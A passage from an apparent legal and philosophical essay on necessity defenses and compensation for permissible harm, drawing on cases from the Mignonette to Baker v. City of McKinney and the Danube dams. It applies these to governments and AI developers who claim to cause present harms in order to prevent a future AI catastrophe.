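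A defense lawyer could still make the argument at a trial, but the memorandum differed in its timing. On the same day, the same office approved a list of techniques, including waterboarding, for use on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. Officials who read both documents would have learned that they could go ahead and that they had a defense if a prosecutor later disagreed. A prediction about what a court might excuse thus reassured people who had not yet acted, which is the use of necessity that Barak had ruled out three years earlier.

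The department withdrew the memorandum in June 2004, after newspapers published it. That December it issued a replacement without the discussion of defenses, because it considered that discussion unnecessary.

### Blum's lesser-evil defense in the laws of war

In *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"* (2010), Harvard law professor Gabriella Blum looks for a position between a flat ban and a general license in international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. A commander cannot justify breaking these rules by pleading military necessity, because their drafters already took military needs into account. Blum accepts this, but asks why someone who breaks a rule to *reduce* suffering also has no defense, when the rules exist to reduce suffering.

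One of Blum's examples is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure." Soldiers used local residents to help arrest suspected militants, and the army claimed that this lowered the risk to neighbors if an arrest turned violent. Her most extreme example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose defenders say that it saved lives by ending the war. She recognizes the danger of accepting such claims too easily, writing that the laws of war would collapse if a state could justify carpet-bombing an enemy capital by saying that it was shortening the war.

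Blum therefore proposes only a justification for breaking the rules, which would stay as they are. Defendants would escape criminal liability if they acted to minimize harm to people other than their own compatriots, could reasonably expect the act to directly cause that result, and had no less harmful way to achieve it.

This last limit probably would not hold. The Early Warning Procedure was a standing practice, and an army that could justify each use of it would have little reason not to put it in written orders. The Israeli interrogation cases suggest that a defense can quickly become part of an organization's instructions. Blum could reply that the present law is worse, because it makes a criminal of someone who saves a village by breaking a rule. That seems right for a soldier who acts once, on the spot, but less convincing for a general staff that sets policy.

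The limit on whose suffering counts is more useful, and it would apply well to AI. States usually break the laws of war to benefit their own side, and Blum's test would not count that benefit. A government that tolerated injuries to foreigners so that its own companies stayed ahead could not count the safety of its own citizens. It would have to show that its act would directly make other people safer, including the foreigners it was willing to hurt, and few arguments about winning an AI race would meet that requirement.

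### Machines programmed before the emergency

Some decisions about emergencies have to be made in advance. A human driver whose brakes fail reacts in a fraction of a second, and a court can judge the reaction with some sympathy. A self-driving car follows instructions that somebody wrote perhaps years before the crash, and thousands of other cars follow the same instructions.

The older legal examples are therefore less helpful than they seem. In 1951 the German criminal lawyer Hans Welzel described a railway official who sees a runaway freight car heading for a crowded passenger train and switches the car onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official did not deserve blame. That judgment is about whether to punish one frightened man, so it doesn't settle how a railway should program its switches.

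The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio (2017) examined what the law of necessity implies for such programs. He pointed out that if necessity only excused weakness under pressure, as in *Perka*, it could not cover a programmer, who is under no such pressure. He relied instead on the twins' case, which shows that the law sometimes allows even a killing after calm deliberation. He concluded that manufacturers may program cars to wreck property in order to save people, but not to hit bystanders who would otherwise have been safe, even to save a larger number.

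One of his examples shows that a choice can be sensible in a single case but harmful as a policy. If a crash is unavoidable, it may seem best to steer into the sturdier of two cars, because its passengers are more likely to survive. If every self-driving car did this, people who bought sturdier cars would be hit more often. Fewer people would then buy them, and the roads could become more dangerous. Anyone writing a policy has to consider this effect, which a judge reviewing a single crash would not need to think about.

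Santoni de Sio also argued that a public authority, preferably an elected one, should decide when cars may deliberately target anyone. Manufacturers have a duty to their passengers, and he thought that if left to decide, they might protect customers at the expense of everyone else. In 2016 journalists quoted a Mercedes manager as saying that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The company said the journalists had misquoted him.

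Ivó Coca-Vila (2018), a criminal law scholar, also rejected programming cars simply to minimize harm. He argued that the program should follow the legal positions of the people involved, such as who is responsible for the danger and who has a right to be left out of it. On this approach, a car may not swerve into a pedestrian on the sidewalk just because there are two people in the road.

A German government ethics commission reported in 2017 that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not deserve blame. It added that courts make such judgments afterward, in light of special circumstances, and that these judgments are hard to turn into general instructions for a machine. Barak had said much the same about interrogators.

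The commission opposed offsetting victims against one another and any program that chooses between them by age, sex or health. But it allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, as long as the people who create traffic risks do not sacrifice people who have no part in them. These positions can be consistent. A car that brakes in whatever way is likely to hurt the fewest people has not selected a victim in advance. Swerving onto the sidewalk would move the danger to someone who was safe, just as the dam operator moved it to the farmer.

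A 2021 German law on self-driving cars requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above property and animals and, when every option endangers human life, does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law does not settle whether the system may hit one person to avoid hitting three. Parliament's caution is understandable, given the decision on hijacked planes, but the software will still do something in that situation, and without a public rule, an engineer at a car company will have decided what it does.

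Emergency plans are therefore not always suspect. Hospitals and power companies should decide in advance what they will do in a crisis. Advance planning is more of a problem when the plan is to break the law, as it usually is for protesters. *People v. Hsiung*, a California case about an animal-rights activist, raises this problem. Barak and Santoni de Sio both think that a decision made in advance, for many cases, should come from someone with the authority to make it.

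### Speed limits and medicines

A defender of present AI harms can reply that governments routinely make policy knowing that some people will die as a result, and they don't plead necessity. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, many states raised theirs. The epidemiologist Lee Friedman and colleagues (2009) estimated that the higher limits caused about 12,500 deaths over the following decade. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million and may reject a safety measure that costs more than that per death prevented. Drug regulators approve medicines that they expect to kill a few patients. Few people think these officials should have to prove in court that an emergency compelled them. AI policy may be the same kind of decision, in which case necessity is the wrong comparison.

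This reply is correct for most accidental harm from AI. The company with the medical chatbot is more like a drug company than like the sailors of the *Mignonette*. Regulators can approve a product merely because it is useful, but no court would accept usefulness alone as grounds for a necessity defense.

But the reply helps regulators more than developers, because the officials in these examples have public authority that a private company lacks. Voters can remove the legislators who raised the speed limit, but almost nobody outside an AI company can remove the people who decide how many injuries to accept for the sake of its safety strategy. Those people also often profit from the decision, which is the problem Coleridge saw in letting Dudley and Stephens judge their own necessity.

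Officials also act through general rules that they publish beforehand. A speed limit applies to the legislators who voted for it and to their children, and most people on the road both impose the risk and gain from it. By contrast, the people an AI product injures may never have used it, and the company is unlikely to publish its estimate of how many injuries are acceptable.

Drug approvals are also subject to review. Drug companies must present trial results before regulators approve a medicine, and doctors report side effects afterward. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Affected people can often challenge a regulator's decision in court. An AI company that accepts harm today to prevent a catastrophe in ten years offers a benefit that nobody can measure in a trial. If the catastrophe never comes, the company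 and its critics will disagree about whether the plan worked or there was never much danger.

Medical regulation also covers experiments that may harm some people so that others can learn. Researchers ordinarily need the consent of anyone on whom they test a new drug, and an ethics committee must approve the experiment. They may not enroll people without telling them, even if the results would save many future patients. A developer who says that society learns to control AI by releasing flawed systems is describing something like an experiment. Under the rules for medicines, that argument would justify asking for volunteers but not exposing people without their consent.

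This answer has limits. Barak's principle that nobody may infringe rights without a statute was a rule for the state. Most companies sell most products without asking a regulator first, and courts deal with injuries later through negligence law, so a private developer does not need special authority to sell a reasonably safe chatbot. The principle matters for AI when a developer wants an exemption from the ordinary rules, which is for a legislature to grant. One example is permission to release a system the developer knows is unreasonably dangerous, on the grounds that a worse company would otherwise win.

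Legislatures can be slow, ignorant or friendly to the industry they regulate, and a person who expects a catastrophe soon may have no patience with them. This is the most serious form of Kedmi's worry. If a dangerous system is escaping tonight, an engineer who breaks into another company's servers to stop it should not wait for a bill to pass, and could plead necessity afterward. The argument is much weaker for a ten-year program of harmful releases, because a longer danger leaves more chances to ask for public authority. If lawmakers consider the request and refuse, their decision settles whether the developer may proceed.

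A resident who pulled down a neighbor's house to make a firebreak had to rely on necessity, but cities that burned often had good reason to make rules. In the early nineteenth century, New York gave its mayor the power to order buildings destroyed to stop a fire if two aldermen agreed. The law let many of the owners claim payment for their losses.

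## The view that those harmed out of necessity must be compensated

Some judges and philosophers think that a power to destroy property in an emergency should come with a duty to pay for what is destroyed, as it partly did under New York's firebreak law. On their view, necessity can make it permissible to harm someone, but the person harmed still has a claim to compensation.

A criminal court does not usually decide whether the people harmed must be compensated. Whether it treats necessity as a justification or an excuse, an acquittal means only that the state will not punish the defendant, and the owner of damaged property may still sue for the cost. The law of civil wrongs, which governs those lawsuits, distinguishes two kinds of necessity. Private necessity means harming another's property to protect a few people's interests, and American courts generally make the person who did the harm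 pay for it. Public necessity means harming property to protect the public, and the owner traditionally gets nothing. People who cause harm to prevent an AI catastrophe say they are protecting everyone, so the traditional rule would give their victims the weakest claim to compensation in the cases where the supposed benefit is greatest.

### Two docks in a storm

Sylvester Ploof alleged that he was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm blew up. He said he tied his sloop to a dock on Henry Putnam's island, but Putnam's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the sloop on the shore and injured the family. Putnam argued that these allegations, even if true, gave Ploof no legal claim. The Supreme Court of Vermont held in *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908) that necessity gave Ploof a right to use the dock, so Putnam could be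 liable for his servant's act.

The court relied partly on Mouse's Case, an old English decision about a ferry from Gravesend to London with 47 passengers. During a storm, one passenger saved the others by throwing another man's casket overboard, and he owed nothing for it. But if the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could recover the loss from him. An AI company that helped create the danger it is responding to looks more like the ferryman than the passenger.

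A year after Ploof's storm, the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth in a 50-mile-an-hour wind, and no tug could come for it. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope that wore out, while the waves pounded the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage to it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown good judgment and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock."

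The majority compared the crew to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it once he can. It also said that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, because nobody would have chosen that damage.

Justice Lewis dissented. He pointed out that, by the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the crew had used the thick ropes from the start, and he could not see why replacing ropes should create a debt. He also thought that people who build docks and contract with ships accept the risk of storms. He was right about the ropes, but the majority did not need to rely on their replacement, because the crew chose to stay at the dock whichever ropes they used. His point about contracts is better, and an AI company could similarly say that its users accepted the risk of mistakes, though it could not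 say this about bystanders.

The duty to pay also helps to test whether the harm was worthwhile. A shipowner who must pay for damage to the dock gains by staying moored only if the expected loss to the ship from leaving is greater than that damage. Lord Coleridge worried about letting people judge a necessity from which they profit, and their judgment is easier to trust when they must also pay for the harm.

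### Why a permitted harm leaves a debt

The standard example comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977). A backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, breaks a window, and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was surely justified, and that almost everyone would agree she owes the owner compensation.

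He explained the debt with a distinction taken from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means doing so wrongly. The backpacker infringes the owner's right without violating it. The owner still has that right in the emergency, which is why the backpacker has to pay.

Someone could object that property rights, properly described, have an exception for blizzards, so the backpacker didn't infringe the owner's rights. Feinberg answered that sympathy or charity toward the owner would then be appropriate, but the backpacker could hardly have a *duty* to compensate him. This reply works only if a duty to compensate must come from an infringed right, which Steel (2026) denies in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*. On his account, the backpacker owes fair payment for an exceptional permission to use someone else's resources in a way that causes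 harm.

The two accounts have the same implications for the cabin and the dock, but they could differ over AI. If a delivery robot swerves away from a crowd and breaks a pedestrian's leg, Feinberg's account can readily explain why somebody owes her compensation, since she has a right not to be injured. Steel's account can explain it only if injuring her counts as using her resources, which is a less natural description. Feinberg's explanation therefore seems more useful for AI harms, even if Steel's is better for the dock case.

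### The house in the path of the fire

On December 24, 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house and store with gunpowder. The owners, Pascal Surocco and others, were carrying out their goods at the time and could have saved more of them, perhaps all, if Geary had waited. The fire reached the site within minutes. The owners sued Geary for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but the Supreme Court of California overturned the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

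The court reasoned that a house about to spread a fire is a nuisance, which people may lawfully remove. Without that rule, the court feared, a single obstinate owner could let the whole city burn to protect one house that was going to burn anyway. California's constitution required payment for private property taken for public use, but the court held that destroying a house to stop a fire was not such a taking. It also denied compensation for the goods, because waiting for owners to remove them would often make the demolition useless.

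Most of this reasoning supports Geary's right to destroy the house but not the refusal to pay for it. A city can destroy a house over its owner's objection and compensate the owner later. The fact that the house was doomed is a better reason not to pay, since a building with a few minutes left is worth very little, but that reason doesn't apply to the goods, which were not doomed.

The owners' suit against Geary himself also raised a practical problem, because an official who might have to pay personally for every demolished house could hesitate while a city burned. That is a good reason to protect the official, but the public could still pay. Geary's own lawyers suggested that if anyone had to pay, it should be the people whose property the demolition had saved. This idea came from general average, a rule of maritime law under which the owners of a ship and its surviving cargo share the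 loss when the crew throws some cargo overboard. The court hoped that the legislature would provide for compensation.

New York's legislature had already provided for compensation, within limits. According to one of the opinions in *Russell v. Mayor of New-York*, the statute covered the owner of a destroyed building, people with an interest in it and, on a generous reading, their belongings. A merchant who had only left goods in someone else's warehouse would have had no claim.

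### Houses that police destroy

The modern American dispute is mostly about damage done by police. The Takings Clause of the U.S. Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation." In July 2020 a fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He let the girl go but told police he planned to shoot it out. They fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the doors and flattened the fence, then found that he had killed himself. The damage was about $50,000. Baker's insurer refused to cover it, as home insurers generally do when the government causes the damage.

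A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award. It held that the Takings Clause requires no payment when officers have to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker's claim failed because everyone agreed that the police had acted properly, whereas the rule in *Vincent* required the shipowner to pay despite using good judgment.

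The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Baker v. City of McKinney*. In a statement joined by Justice Gorsuch, Justice Sotomayor (2024) called the question serious but did not answer it. She observed that the city would have had to pay if it had razed the house for a park. It destroyed the house for a different public benefit, and under the Fifth Circuit's decision "Baker alone must bear the cost." She also quoted an earlier decision saying that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people carry burdens that the whole public should share.

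Sotomayor distinguished necessary destruction from inevitable destruction. The Supreme Court had refused payment for a building that firefighters destroyed to stop a fire, and for oil facilities that the army wrecked to keep them from an invading enemy. Those owners would probably have lost their property anyway, but Baker would not have, so the older cases do not settle hers. This distinction also explains what is persuasive in *Surocco*, and it would help most victims of AI harms, who, like Baker, were safe until somebody acted.

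Appeals courts have nevertheless continued to rule against owners. Police in South Bend, Indiana, did $16,000 of damage to Amy Hadley's home while searching for a fugitive who was not there. The Seventh Circuit (2025) held that the federal constitution did not entitle her to compensation, because its precedents exempt police damage in general, even when the search was a mistake. She is also seeking payment under Indiana's constitution, according to the Institute for Justice's *South Bend Mom Will Keep Fighting for Compensation after Wrong House Raid* (2025). The Ninth Circuit likewise ruled against Carlos Pena in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). A gunman had thrown him out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside for thirteen hours, and police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into it. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two more cases about police and the Takings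 Clause, as Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* reported, so the lower courts remain divided.

Cost does not seem to be a good excuse for not compensating people. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) found that governments often refuse to pay for such damage although they could easily afford it. The institute represents Hadley, so it has a stake in the dispute.

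*The Defence of Public Necessity* (Beswick, 2025, *Modern Law Review*) covers similar questions in English law. In *Rigby and another v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), police fired a gas canister into a gunsmith's shop to drive out a dangerous man, and the shop burned down. The judge accepted that necessity might be a defense to a claim for property damage, but still made the police pay because they had negligently fired the canister with no firefighting equipment at hand. Likewise, an AI company might be right to take an emergency measure and still owe its victims compensation for carrying out the measure carelessly.

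In *Take in Case of Emergency*, Smith (2025) warns that courts and academics are stretching necessity from emergencies to all kinds of social problems, which lets governments destroy property without paying. This could easily happen with AI. A government that described the whole competition to build advanced AI as an emergency might use the same argument for years to avoid paying the people it harmed.

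### Who should pay for AI harms

A developer that releases a flawed system to stay ahead of reckless rivals may say that it is protecting humanity, but it is also protecting its own business, much as the owner of the *Reynolds* was protecting a ship. If stressing the public benefit let a company avoid paying compensation, every company would do it. A private company that keeps the profits should therefore normally fall under the private rule.

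The Minnesota court noted that nothing belonging to the dock owners had caused the danger. This matters when the thing destroyed is an AI system. If a government has to wreck a company's servers to stop the AI running on them from attacking hospitals, the company has little claim to payment because, like the owner of a burning house, it owns the source of the danger. Another business that kept its records on those servers has a strong claim, since it is in the dock owners' position.

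Suppose a company learns that criminals are about to use a flaw in its AI system to shut down the water supply for 10 million people. The company can prevent this by turning the system off tonight. That would save each of the 10 million an expected $20, or $200 million in total, and would save the company $8 million. But 50 patients, all of whom the company can name, use the system to control the pumps that deliver their medicine. Turning it off will injure them, at a cost of $400,000 each, or $20 million in total.

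| | Each of the 50 patients | Each of the 10 million | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | Loses $400,000 | Gains $20 | Gains $8 million |
| The company pays | Breaks even financially | Gains $20 | Loses $12 million |
| A public fund pays | Breaks even financially | Gains $18 | Gains $8 million |

The total gain is $188 million in every row, so a simple comparison of harms gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Without payment, though, 50 people suffer serious injuries so that millions of others can each be $20 better off. Sotomayor made the same complaint, on a smaller scale, about Baker's house.

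Making the company pay gives it a reason to prevent the injuries, an advantage the table does not show. Suppose it could keep the 50 pumps running on separate computers for $5 million. It would spend that money if it would otherwise owe the patients $20 million, but if it owed them nothing, it would save money by letting them be injured. If there is no way to protect the pumps, however, a company that has to pay would lose $12 million by turning the system off, which is the right thing to do. It might leave the system on unless it expected to be liable for the attack as well.

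A public fund avoids that problem. Charging each of the 10 million people $2 would cover the injuries, and Geary's lawyers had roughly this in mind. Eggert's argument in *Compensating beneficiaries* supports this kind of arrangement, since it holds that the duty to compensate need not fall on whoever caused the harm. But with a fund, the company again has no financial reason to protect the pumps. A sensible compromise would be for the fund to pay the patients at once, then recover the money from the company if it had ignored a safer option.

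The fund should also cover only measures that a public authority has approved or would clearly have approved. Otherwise a company could call its ordinary business strategy catastrophe prevention and have taxpayers pay for the harm it causes. Nobody knows whether releasing a chatbot will make extinction slightly less likely, whereas the effect of turning off the system in the example is known in advance.

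Eggert argues that compensation must sometimes depend on what people *ought* to have done, rather than on a guess about what would otherwise have happened. This matters if a developer claims that an injured person has no complaint because the measure saved her from dying in a catastrophe and so left her better off overall. If the company ought to have fixed the flaw a year earlier, it should compare the patient's condition with the condition she would have been in after that repair, and it owes her for the whole injury.

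If the benefits of a measure are enormous, compensating a few victims costs little by comparison. A developer undermines its own argument if it says that preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice but that paying the injured would be too expensive.

### Deaths, unknown victims and unproved causes

Someone killed out of necessity cannot be compensated the way the owner of a damaged dock can. Feinberg discussed a case in which an attacker ties a child to the front of his tank, and the person he is attacking can survive only by blowing it up. Feinberg thought the survivor would have a strong obligation to "set things straight somehow" with the child's parents. Payment can help the parents, and it may be the least that the survivor owes them, but the child receives nothing. A promise to support Richard Parker's family would not have given Dudley any better right to kill the boy.

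Some victims are impossible to find. The medical chatbot described earlier was expected to kill about ten of its 100 million users, and many of those deaths would look like ordinary illness. The company could instead pay all users in advance for the risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million, so a one in ten million chance of dying would be worth about $1.30. Each user, including the ten who die, would receive that amount. The company would pay about $130 million in total, nearly all of it to people who were never hurt.

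In other cases the victims are known but the cause is not. Suppose 100 people in a city normally suffer a certain injury each year, and the number rises to 120 after an AI system's release. The system probably caused 20 of the injuries, but the chance that it caused any one victim's injury is only one in six. American civil courts normally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 120 could lose their cases. A court could instead make the company pay each of them a sixth of their loss. The company would then pay the right total, but its 20 actual victims would go mostly uncompensated. People who are already suing AI developers over alleged injuries may face this difficulty.

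The American compensation program for vaccine injuries shows how a fund can deal with part of the problem. A small tax on each dose has funded it since the late 1980s, and it presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time. The list depends on decades of research into what vaccines do. Nobody could yet write a comparable list for AI systems, which have many more uses and change every few months.

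The largest gap in compensation is the catastrophe itself, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue or to pay. A company may do too little to reduce the risk of extinction if it must pay for every injury it causes in doing so but could never be made to pay for causing extinction. Liability for present harms therefore cannot replace rules against creating the danger.

### Whether payment becomes a price

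Critics object that a duty to pay turns rights into something the rich can buy. A company with enough money could injure anyone it liked and treat the compensation as a business expense. Some evidence suggests that people come to see penalties this way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied Israeli day-care centers that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they did not fall when the centers dropped the fine. Many parents seem to have concluded that they were paying for extra care.

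But in the necessity cases, the emergency makes the act permissible, not the payment. The storm gave the crew of the *Reynolds* a reason to stay at the dock, and the $500 was paid afterward. On a calm day, the dock's owners could have told the ship to leave, however much its owner offered them. The backpacker's emergency likewise justifies breaking into the cabin, whereas someone who breaks in for a holiday is a burglar even if he leaves enough cash to cover the window.

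The objection is stronger against Steel's account than against Feinberg's, because "fair payment" for a permission sounds rather like rent. Steel can reply that the permission is exceptional and comes from the emergency, so nobody can obtain it just by paying. This reply works well for a single storm but is less convincing for an AI company that expects to injure about the same number of people every quarter and budgets for their claims, because the harm is then no longer exceptional. Such a company needs permission from the people it puts at risk or from a public authority, and courts should be willing to order it to stop even if it has paid every claim in full.

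## How near and how probable the catastrophe must be

A harm that recurs every quarter is not an emergency. An AI catastrophe would be exceptional, but most people who fear one do not expect it this week, and many think it is unlikely. Whether such a catastrophe could support a plea of necessity depends on how soon it would come, how likely it is, and how soon somebody must act to stop it. People often treat these as one question, although the answers can be very different.

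Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth in thirty years, and a spacecraft can deflect it only if launched within two years. The harm is distant but nearly certain, and there is little time to act. If a stranger waves what is probably a toy gun, the harm is unlikely, but someone may die within seconds if the gun is real. A warning that humanity has two years to deal with AI could mean that the catastrophe will come in two years, or that the last chance to prevent a later one will have passed by then. Under either reading, the probability of the catastrophe is still unspecified.

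### What imminence is for

On Tiffany and Anderson's account, imminence matters as evidence of how probable the harm is and whether there are other ways to prevent it. A flood that has reached the edge of town will almost certainly enter it, while one forecast for next spring may never come. Long-range predictions are usually less accurate, so a court that requires imminence avoids relying on the least accurate ones. There are also fewer alternatives as the harm gets closer. An hour before a fire arrives, a resident can do little except pull down a house in its path, but with a year's notice the town could buy the house.

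The imminence requirement is also meant to limit private judgment. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, argues that imminence is more than a proxy for necessity, because people may use private force only when institutions cannot protect them. On this account, a woman who learns that a neighbor plans to burn down her house next month should go to the police, even if her prediction is very reliable. If the police refuse to come, the reason for making her wait is much weaker. Protesters against AI companies could compare their position to hers, since governments have not stopped the companies, although a government that considers a danger and chooses light regulation is different from a police force that ignores a call for help.

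*Defending Imminence* offers another explanation for the imminence requirement in self-defense. If self-defense is a right to respond to aggression, an imminent attack is the act that turns a potential threat into an aggressor. This is a problem for protesters who compare AI companies to gunmen, because a company that is years away from building a dangerous system has not yet begun anything like an attack. The explanation matters less for necessity, which does not require an aggressor and can apply to dangers such as a flood, or to harming a neighbor whose house stands in the path of a fire.

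### The case for relaxing it

If imminence is only evidence, courts should be able to do without it when they have better evidence, as the Model Penal Code allows. The dam operator with the jamming gate, the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins and the interrogator in Aharon Barak's example of a slow time bomb all had to act well before the harm, but in each case the harm was nearly certain.

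The official commentary published by the Hawaii State Legislature compares necessity to self-defense against a raised knife. It quotes an English textbook's argument that if necessity is unavailable even where there is "a high degree of probability of disastrous consequences," it can never be available. This is right, since requiring certainty would abolish the defense. But the argument does not support someone who acts against a danger that is both distant and unlikely.

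The Indian Penal Code of 1860 made it a question of fact whether the harm to be avoided was "of such a nature and so imminent" as to justify or excuse the risk. That wording seems to let a court weigh how bad a harm is together with how near it is, so a terrible harm might not have to be as close. In one of the code's illustrations, a ship's captain will inevitably run down a boat carrying twenty or thirty passengers unless he changes course, but changing course risks hitting a boat with two people in it. He would be risking a smaller disaster to avoid a certain, larger one. The argument for accepting present AI harms usually reverses this, since it accepts nearly certain injuries to reduce the chance of a disaster that may never happen.

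### The dams on the Danube

The best-known judicial discussion of a distant danger comes from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between countries. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, including works at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned that part of the project in October. It later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity" because it feared that the project would lower the groundwater, destroy wildlife and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split, replied that these fears were exaggerated and that engineers could have fixed most of the problems.

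In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that a country's natural environment can be important enough to support a plea of necessity. It also held that a peril can be "imminent," "however far off it might be," once it is shown to be "certain and inevitable." An asteroid certain to hit in thirty years would pass this test. But the court required proof of the peril at the time the country acted, and the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough.

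Hungary failed the test. The court found the dangers from the upstream reservoir long-term and uncertain, partly because the two countries had not yet settled how they would run the power plant. The threat to Budapest's water was more pressing, but it came largely from earlier digging for building materials, which had already deepened the riverbed. Hungary could also have dumped gravel into the river or treated the water, though treatment would have cost more. The judges did not need to decide whose science was better, because Hungary's case would have failed either way.

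Some of the strongest evidence against Hungary came from its own scientists. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences wrote that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. On that view, Hungary could have proved the danger only by building the project it feared. That might be tolerable when the risk is to a wetland that could partly recover, but it would be a terrible way to find out whether an AI system can cause extinction.

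The court's test also disadvantages people who admit uncertainty. Hungary repeatedly did so and asked for more studies, and the court treated those uncertainties as insufficient to establish a peril. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten fails the test immediately, while one who calls it inevitable at least makes the kind of claim the test requires. The need for proof reduces this unfairness, because the second researcher must still show that the catastrophe is inevitable.

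### Article 25

The court applied a draft rule. A later version is Article 25 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when countries are responsible for breaking international law. The article governs countries, so an AI company could not plead it. But it is the nearest thing in international law to a choice-of-evils statute, and governments may well want to use it if they come to fear one another's AI projects.

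Suppose a country cuts off a neighbor's supply of AI chips, in breach of a trade agreement, because it believes the neighbor's laboratory is about to build a system nobody can control. Under Article 25, the cutoff must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril." Survival is an essential interest and extinction is a grave peril, but imminence is harder to establish. According to the commission's commentary, published by the United Nations, the country must establish the peril objectively, not merely fear that it is possible. The commentary allows slightly more scientific doubt than the judgment does. It acknowledges that informed experts will often disagree, and that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

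The cutoff would not be the "only way" if the country had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The commentary counts cooperation with other countries as an option, and draft treaties for this purpose already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would commit its members not to develop superintelligence and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent its development elsewhere. The paper contrasts this agreement with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which contains a threat that already exists, whereas the agreement is meant to stop one from arising. A draft treaty is not an available remedy until governments agree to it, but a country that had never tried to negotiate could hardly claim that breaking its promises was the only way.

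The country must also avoid seriously impairing an essential interest of its neighbor or of the international community, and it loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the danger. This last rule counted against Hungary, which had signed the treaty after many studies of the project and had asked to speed up the work only three months before stopping it. A government that spent years encouraging its companies to race the neighbor's laboratory might have the same problem. Even if the plea succeeds, the country must resume its obligations when the necessity ends, and it may still owe compensation. Hungary accepted that it would owe its partner compensation in any case.

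Bombing the laboratory would be different, because Article 26 denies the plea for any breach of a peremptory norm, one of the few rules of international law that allow no exceptions. The commentary adds that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on the use of force already regulate. According to the ICRC's *Necessity (as a defence)*, the laws of war also exclude the plea unless a particular rule expressly allows it. There is good historical reason for this caution, since Germany claimed necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

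Two of the commentary's examples come closer to what a worried government might reasonably do. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil toward the English coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil after other remedies had failed, and no country protested. Britain acted after the harm had started, but Russia acted at an earlier stage in 1893, when it banned the hunting of fur seals in part of the high seas because it feared that hunters would wipe out the population. Extinction might have been years away, but the hunting season was about to open. Russia described the ban as precautionary and provisional, and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. An early act against an AI danger, if it could ever qualify, would probably have to resemble Russia's ban, which was tied to a date, easy to reverse and followed by an offer to negotiate.

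### Eight thousand deaths, or 160

People who want to act early against an unlikely catastrophe often rely on expected values. An expected number of deaths is an average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The figure of 8,000 lives for a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction comes from this calculation:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

This assumes that the measure works. Suppose that it has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. A developer's safety research might help to control AI, for example, but it might also make AI more capable and speed up its competitors. The expected benefit is now much smaller:

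(0.51 × 8,000) − (0.49 × 8,000) = 4,080 − 3,920 = 160

| Chance that the measure helps | Size of the harm if it backfires | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | None | 8,000 deaths averted |
| 51 percent | Same size as the benefit | 160 deaths averted |
| 50 percent | Same size as the benefit | No change |
| 49 percent | Same size as the benefit | 160 deaths caused |
| 51 percent | Twice the benefit | 3,760 deaths caused |

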